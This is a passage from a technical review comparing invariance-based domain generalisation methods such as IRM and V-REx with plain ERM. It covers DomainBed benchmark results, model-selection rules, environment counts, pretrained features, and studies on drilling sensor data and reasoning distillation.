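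Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, draw attention to label errors concentrated in minority groups. The counting argument behind Qiao and Low's theorem shows why these are so harmful. A flipped majority label is an exception to both the invariant rule and the spurious one, so only minority flips change the difference between the two rules' numbers of exceptions. With 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.99$, flipping a quarter of the ten minority labels reduces the invariant classifier's advantage from ten examples to 7.5 minus 2.5, or five. Flipping a quarter of all labels would reduce it by the same amount, but here the overall noise rate is only 0.25%.

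Their method, POTER, judges training examples by their features instead of their loss. It compares each example's features with those of a small reference set in which minority groups have extra weight, and gives more weight to examples that help to match the reference set. A mislabelled example usually looks unlike the reference examples of its recorded class, so it receives little weight. Jo and colleagues report higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods under both uniform and concentrated noise. The reference set must come from the test distribution and have correct labels and known groups, information that domain generalisation normally does not use.

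## Evidence from benchmarks and real data

With real data, unlike constructed examples, we usually can't tell which features are spurious or calculate what each method should learn, so we compare the methods' accuracy in environments that supplied no training data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, the standard test framework for this comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had co-written the IRM paper the year before.

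### How DomainBed works

The first version of DomainBed compared nine methods on seven image datasets. Two are artificial, Colored MNIST and a set of rotated digits. The other five, among them PACS and VLCS, contain photographs and drawings from different sources. For each method and dataset, the procedure is:

1. Hold out one environment for testing, and split each of the others into 80% for training and 20% for validation.
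2. Train 20 networks with randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty strength.
3. Choose one of the 20 by a fixed rule and measure its accuracy in the held-out environment.
4. Repeat this with every environment held out in turn, and average the results.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and they compared three such rules. The first picks the network with the highest accuracy on the pooled validation data from the training environments. The second holds out each training environment in turn and picks the settings that perform best on average in the held-out environments. The third uses validation data from the test environment, which a real user wouldn't have, so they treat its results only as an indication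 of what better selection might achieve.

The table gives accuracies in percent for the first and third rules.

| Dataset | ERM, training data guide selection | IRM, training data guide selection | ERM, test data guide selection | IRM, test data guide selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
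| PACS | 85.7 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| OfficeHome | 67.5 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
| Average | 67.0 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than a point under the same selection rule. Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx, which was not among the nine, in the same framework with the first rule. It scored 85.8% on PACS, against 85.7% for ERM and 84.4% for IRM, and all three scored about 52% on Colored MNIST. The standard errors on PACS are 0.5 points for ERM and 1.1 for IRM, so none of these differences is convincing.

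### Why Colored MNIST falls to 52%

In section 3, IRM and V-REx reached 67% to 69% on Colored MNIST with settings tuned on the test environment. A different selection rule and a different average explain the fall to 52%.

DomainBed holds out each of the three environments in turn, whereas the original experiment always tested on the one with reversed colours. If we train on two of the environments and keep the rule with the highest pooled accuracy, we get:

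| Colour wrong in test environment | Colour wrong in training environments | Most accurate rule in training | Its test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% and 20% | Colour | 10% |
| 20% | 10% and 90% | Shape | 75% |
| 10% | 20% and 90% | Shape | 75% |

The average is 53%, or 52% for a real network, which reaches about 73% instead of 75% when it ignores colour. In the second and third rows, colour is nearly useless on the pooled data, so ERM already learns shape and the invariance methods can barely improve on it. They can gain only in the first row, where an overall score of 52% implies an accuracy of about 10%. On a like-for-like comparison, accuracy therefore falls from almost 70% to about 10%.

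The selection rule accounts for that fall. With the reversed environment held out, a colour-based network classifies 85% of the validation images correctly, and a shape-based one at most 75%. The rule therefore picks a network that uses colour even if the random search also produces one that ignores it. IRM's average rises to 70.2% when test data are used for selection, so the search did produce networks that ignore colour.

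Holding out a second environment for validation doesn't solve the problem, because only one then remains for training. The variance of the risks is therefore zero, and there is no other training environment for IRM to compare it with. With this validation method, the averages were 34.2% for ERM and 36.3% for IRM.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention two other ways to choose settings. Krueger and colleagues suggest choosing them on a separate dataset that has several environments, which works only if the two datasets need similar settings. Others choose by the value of the training objective, including the penalty. But changing the penalty strength changes the scale of the objective, so its values are hard to compare between networks trained with different strengths.

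### Model selection on photographs

Poor model selection explains the result on Colored MNIST, but not the results on the other datasets. When models are selected using test data, IRM's average accuracy is slightly higher than ERM's, but only because of Colored MNIST. Over the other six datasets, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM 69.0%. On PACS, selecting with test data improves ERM by 1.4 points and IRM by 0.2.

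Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, studied the related choice of when to stop training. They trained 540 networks with ERM, IRM, V-REx, group DRO and CORAL (which matches the means and covariances of the features across environments) and saved each network 51 times. Their rule picks the saved version with the most reliable probabilities among those whose validation accuracy is within half a point of the best. On OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, this changed accuracy in the new environment by an average of +0.21 points (95% interval −0.06 to 0.50). The probabilities improved more clearly than the accuracy. In a separate run on OfficeHome, averaging the network's weights over part of its training gave 62.6% accuracy, against 61.0% for the selection rule.

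Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule based on the training environments can always choose the best saved version of a model. If two versions disagree about an input, a new environment could contain only that input, and either version's label could be the correct one. This argument is similar to Zhao's in section 1, and it leaves open whether a rule can work for a restricted set of shifts.

Later comparisons show how much IRM's results depend on the setup. The next table gives IRM's accuracy minus ERM's, in percentage points. The June 2026 figures come from *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026), and the October 2026 figures come from *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026).

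| Dataset | July 2020 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | −1.3 | −2.7 | 0.0 |
| VLCS | +0.7 | – | +0.2 |
| OfficeHome | −0.9 | −8.4 | −0.4 |
| TerraIncognita | +0.7 | −8.5 | – |
| DomainNet | −5.5 | −11.0 | – |

On TerraIncognita, ERM scored 47.2% in both 2020 and June 2026, while IRM fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. For PACS, recent papers such as *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) usually quote 85.5% for ERM and 83.5% for IRM, from the published 2021 version of the DomainBed paper. IRM is never more than a point ahead of ERM in these comparisons, but it can be far behind. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* tested both IRM and V-REx and found no consistent improvement from either.

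### The number and variety of environments

PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita have four environments each, which leaves three for training when one is held out for testing. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, invariance rules out the spurious features only if the environments outnumber them, and photographs surely have more than two spurious features. If a shortage of environments limits IRM's performance, IRM should do better on datasets with many environments.

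*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two such datasets. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, with each year as an environment. iWildCam contains animal pictures from camera traps, with 182 classes and 64 camera locations for training. The table gives means over five runs, in percent. Macro F1 averages over classes, so rare species count as much as common ones. EQRM, the quantile method from section 3, is the most similar to V-REx among the methods compared.

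| Method | FMoW accuracy | FMoW worst region | iWildCam accuracy | iWildCam macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7 | 30.7 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| IRM | 46.7 | 29.1 | 34.6 | 6.2 |
| EQRM | 46.9 | 28.9 | 40.8 | 10.5 |
| LADDER, equal weights | 49.7 | 30.5 | 44.4 | 4.5 |
| LADDER | 50.2 | 31.5 | 61.7 | 11.6 |

With 64 environments, IRM was almost 8 points less accurate than ERM. The gap is uncertain because the standard deviation between runs was 5.5 points for ERM and 10.1 for IRM, but nothing here suggests that more environments fix IRM's poor performance.

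LADDER is based on the idea that the best rule may differ between environments, in which case a single invariant predictor loses accuracy. It learns one representation for predicting the label and another for the style of the pictures, and trains a separate classifier for each training environment. Given unlabelled pictures from a new environment, it measures the distance $d_e$ between their style distribution and that of each training environment. It then averages the scores of the classifiers from the nearest environments with weights proportional to $\exp(-d_e/\tau)$, where a small $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the closest ones.

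On FMoW, most of LADDER's lead does not come from reweighting, since equal weights already give 49.7%. On iWildCam, reweighting adds 17 points of accuracy, but macro F1 is only 0.4 points above ERM's, so the gain must come mainly from common species. LADDER also uses unlabelled test pictures and, on iWildCam, the identity of the camera that took them. ERM, IRM and EQRM have neither, so the comparison shows the value of adapting to the new environment more than a weakness of the penalties.

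Adding environments can even reduce accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues trained CORAL on rotated and coloured digits, and increased the number of environments while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Accuracy rose and then fell from its peak, by 2.6 points with the weakest penalty and 7.9 points with the strongest. They attribute the fall to the growing number of constraints, each of which removes some useful information from the representation. But adding environments also left fewer examples in each one, so the sampling error described in section 4 may have contributed.

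Their experiment on PACS separates the two explanations better because the number of environments stays the same. A network with several specialised parts reached 89.1% accuracy with no alignment, 87.1% when a penalty aligned the features of all environments, and 90.9% when the penalty aligned only those environments that used the same part of the network. This supports the view that some useful features are stable in only some environments, although the penalty again differs from those of IRM and V-REx.

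Two theoretical papers from September 2026 ask how many examples each environment needs. In the paper on sample sizes from section 5, Zheng derives the condition

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\chi}{2\epsilon^2E}+\frac{\kappa d}{\epsilon m}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples per environment, $E$ the number of environments, $\epsilon$ the error we are prepared to accept and $d$ the complexity of the classifier. The remaining symbols depend on the loss, the confidence level and how clearly the classes separate. The second term, which doesn't depend on $E$, is the fixed minimum mentioned in section 5.

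However, the proof wrongly assumes that the classifier trained on the pooled data fits the environments at least as well as separate classifiers trained on each one. The reverse is true. Suppose two environments have the same inputs and opposite labels. Separate classifiers can be perfect, while any shared classifier is wrong half the time on average, however large $N$ is. The condition may hold when the same rule is best in every environment, but the paper doesn't prove this when the best rules differ.

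The companion paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), argues that small samples are sufficient if the penalty on the predictor's complexity is strong enough. The proof bounds the gap between training loss and expected loss by a stability constant $\beta$, the most the average loss can change when we replace one environment. At one step, the proof multiplies the gap by the total number of examples but does not multiply $\beta$, so the resulting bound is far too tight.

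Even with correct proofs, these results would be of little use for unfamiliar environments. Both bounds on the error in a new environment include a term of at least $2\sqrt2\,M$ times the average distance between the new distribution and the training ones, where $M$ is the largest possible loss. If the new distribution doesn't overlap with any of the training ones, this distance is 0.83 and the term is at least about $2.4M$, which exceeds the largest possible loss. Adding more examples doesn't reduce this term.

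### Pretrained features

ERM may be hard to beat because the networks already have good features from pretraining. DomainBed's networks for photographs and drawings are pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ERM scored higher than the best published results of the time when it was used with a larger network than in most earlier studies, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. It reached 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, 77.4% against 75.9% on VLCS, and 67.5% against 65.5% on OfficeHome.

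Data augmentation can partly replace an invariance penalty. DomainBed randomly crops and flips the training images, changes their colours and turns 10% of them grey, which makes colour a less dependable feature. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features. They used none on Colored MNIST, where the feature to remove is already known and removing it would defeat the purpose of the test.

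The choice of network makes a large difference too. Nguyen and colleagues give ERM's accuracy with ResNet-50, the network in the original DomainBed, and with DeiT-S, a small transformer:

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 83.8 | 86.2 |
| OfficeHome | 66.6 | 72.2 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2 | 42.0 |
| DomainNet | 41.6 | 47.3 |

The newer network gains 2 to 6 points on three datasets, more than IRM gained over ERM on any of them. Better pretraining does not help on every dataset, though. The same network loses 5 points on TerraIncognita, whose camera-trap pictures often show animals at night or half hidden.

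If the pretrained features are good enough, the training objective should hardly matter. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* reports this for the photographs in PACS, which resemble ImageNet. With the whole network fine-tuned, ERM reached 95.1%, IRM 95.2% and the paper's own method 95.0%. But good features can't be the whole explanation, because the IRM penalty also made no difference on sketches, where ERM and IRM both scored only 37.6% in the paper's main experiment and had plenty of room to improve.

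### Benchmarks without a strong spurious feature

The photographs and drawings in DomainBed may not contain the problem that IRM and V-REx address. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the pictures look but probably not which label belongs to a picture. This is close to pure covariate shift, where IRM and ERM have the same solution given enough data and a flexible enough model (section 5), so the theory predicts the tie on most of these datasets.

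*Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark with controlled spurious correlations, makes the same point about DomainBed. It adds that Waterbirds and the celebrity portraits have spurious features but no new test environment, while FMoW has new environments but no training correlation that reverses at test time. Colored MNIST has both, but its images are far simpler than real ones.

We can test this explanation by adding a spurious feature to real data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) did so with medical records. Invariance and related methods significantly outperformed ERM only when the added correlation was extreme. In those cases, ERM relied completely on the spurious feature and did worse than chance when the correlation reversed. Even then, the other methods performed far worse than an ERM model trained on data without the added feature.

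This fits the results on Colored MNIST, but it isn't a strong reason to use the penalties. A user would have to suspect that a spurious feature dominates the training data, and would then recover only part of the lost performance. A good result on one benchmark also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared benchmarks in which spurious features cause a similar amount of difficulty. These benchmarks should rank methods similarly but often don't, and the paper concludes that some of them are not valid tests.

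The absence of a spurious feature also can't explain why IRM does much worse than ERM on DomainNet. Group DRO also does much worse there, at 33.7% against ERM's 41.2%. If the shift is covariate, IRM's lower accuracy must come from the practical version of its penalty, either through sampling error or because the penalty slows the learning of useful features.

### Two studies in which the penalties beat ERM

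In oil and gas drilling, stick-slip occurs when the drill bit repeatedly stops and then spins at several times its normal speed. Sensors near the bit can measure this but are expensive. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the severity of stick-slip from 60 seconds of surface measurements, such as torque and drilling speed. They defined severity as the difference between the bit's highest and lowest speed in that minute, divided by its average speed.

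The models were trained on six wells and tested on three others from different fields. The next table shows the error on each test well, averaged over five runs. The error measure compares the predicted and true curves, allowing for small shifts in timing. The adversarial method learns features that a second network can't use to distinguish the wells.

| Test well | Baseline | IRM | Adversarial | Baseline, then fine-tuned on the new well |
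|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.100 |

IRM reduced the error on all three wells, by about 8% on average. Yahia and colleagues also report detecting 60% of severe events with domain generalisation, compared with 20% with the baseline. But the IRM network has several layers that the baseline lacks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. The last column shows the results of a simple alternative, retraining a few layers of the baseline on the first 10% of the new well's labelled data. This did as well as IRM on one well and better on the other two. Unlike IRM, it requires a sensor near the bit for that part of the well.

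Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, compare ERM, IRM and V-REx on a much larger model, LLaMA-2-7B. They train it by distillation, in which a student model learns from the worked solutions of a stronger teacher, here GPT-4.5. The teacher reduced problems to their logical structure and rewrote each one in four domains: mathematics, medicine, law and science. The domains serve as environments, and the logic should stay invariant across them.

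Averaged over four reasoning benchmarks, accuracy on problems from unfamiliar domains was 63.8% for ERM, 66.7% for IRM and 67.3% for V-REx. The order was the same on each benchmark. However, accuracy on familiar problems also rose by about 2 points, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems shrank only from 9.4 points to 8.1. Most of the improvement was therefore not specific to the shift.

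The paper's method, IGA, weakens the parts of each training step on which the domains disagree. The paper's ablation study, which removes one component at a time, casts more serious doubt on the comparison. The table gives accuracy on unfamiliar problems for the study's three benchmarks.

| Training | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 |
| IRM | 69.1 | 64.3 | 72.7 |
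| V-REx | 69.8 | 64.9 | 73.1 |
| IGA's data, one domain only | 65.8 | 61.9 | 70.9 |
| IGA's data, four domains, plain average | 75.1 | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| IGA | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.1 |

Averaging the training steps over four domains without a penalty is ERM on the rewritten problems, and it beats both IRM and V-REx by more than 5 points. The baseline labelled ERM scores within a point of training on one domain, so it probably wasn't trained on the rewritten problems. If IRM and V-REx were, those problems could account for their whole lead over this baseline. Either way, writing the same problem in four domains helped more than either penalty. The penalties also increased the training time per pass through the data from 2.3 hours to 3.8 for IRM and 3.6 for V-REx.

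The split between training and test data had an even larger effect on accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues allowed versions of the same original problem into both sets, IGA's accuracy rose by about 10 points, three times the difference between V-REx and ERM.

### Shift and noise in the same dataset

We predicted in Sections 5 to 8 that the better method depends on which shift and which noise occur together. Testing this on real data requires a dataset with known amounts of covariate shift and noise in each environment. None of these real-data comparisons has both. The versions of PACS and VLCS with added pixel noise or flipped labels have known noise but no measured shift, and in the simulated control tasks shift and noise always occur together.

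The drilling data come closest to the situation in the theory, because the wells differ and the measurements have several kinds of error. Yahia and colleagues describe three, each with an example:

- **Timing errors:** the surface and downhole records drift apart, so some inputs carry the label of a different moment. In one sequence the model predicted 0.77 from a strongly varying torque, but the recorded value was 0.1.
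- **Lost signals:** friction along the pipe can absorb the vibration before it reaches the surface. The model predicted 0.14 when the true value was 0.87.
- **Wrong labels:** a single spike in the bit's speed produces a high index without any stick-slip. The label was 0.72 and the prediction 0.21.

The second resembles input noise, and the third is noise in the target. Lost signals are more common in the horizontal sections of wells. Seven of the nine wells have such a section and the other two are vertical, so the noise probably differs between environments. But the study doesn't count how often each error occurs in each well, and it didn't test V-REx. Counting the errors and running V-REx on the same wells would show whether unequal noise hurts V-REx as much in practice as in the simulations of section 6.
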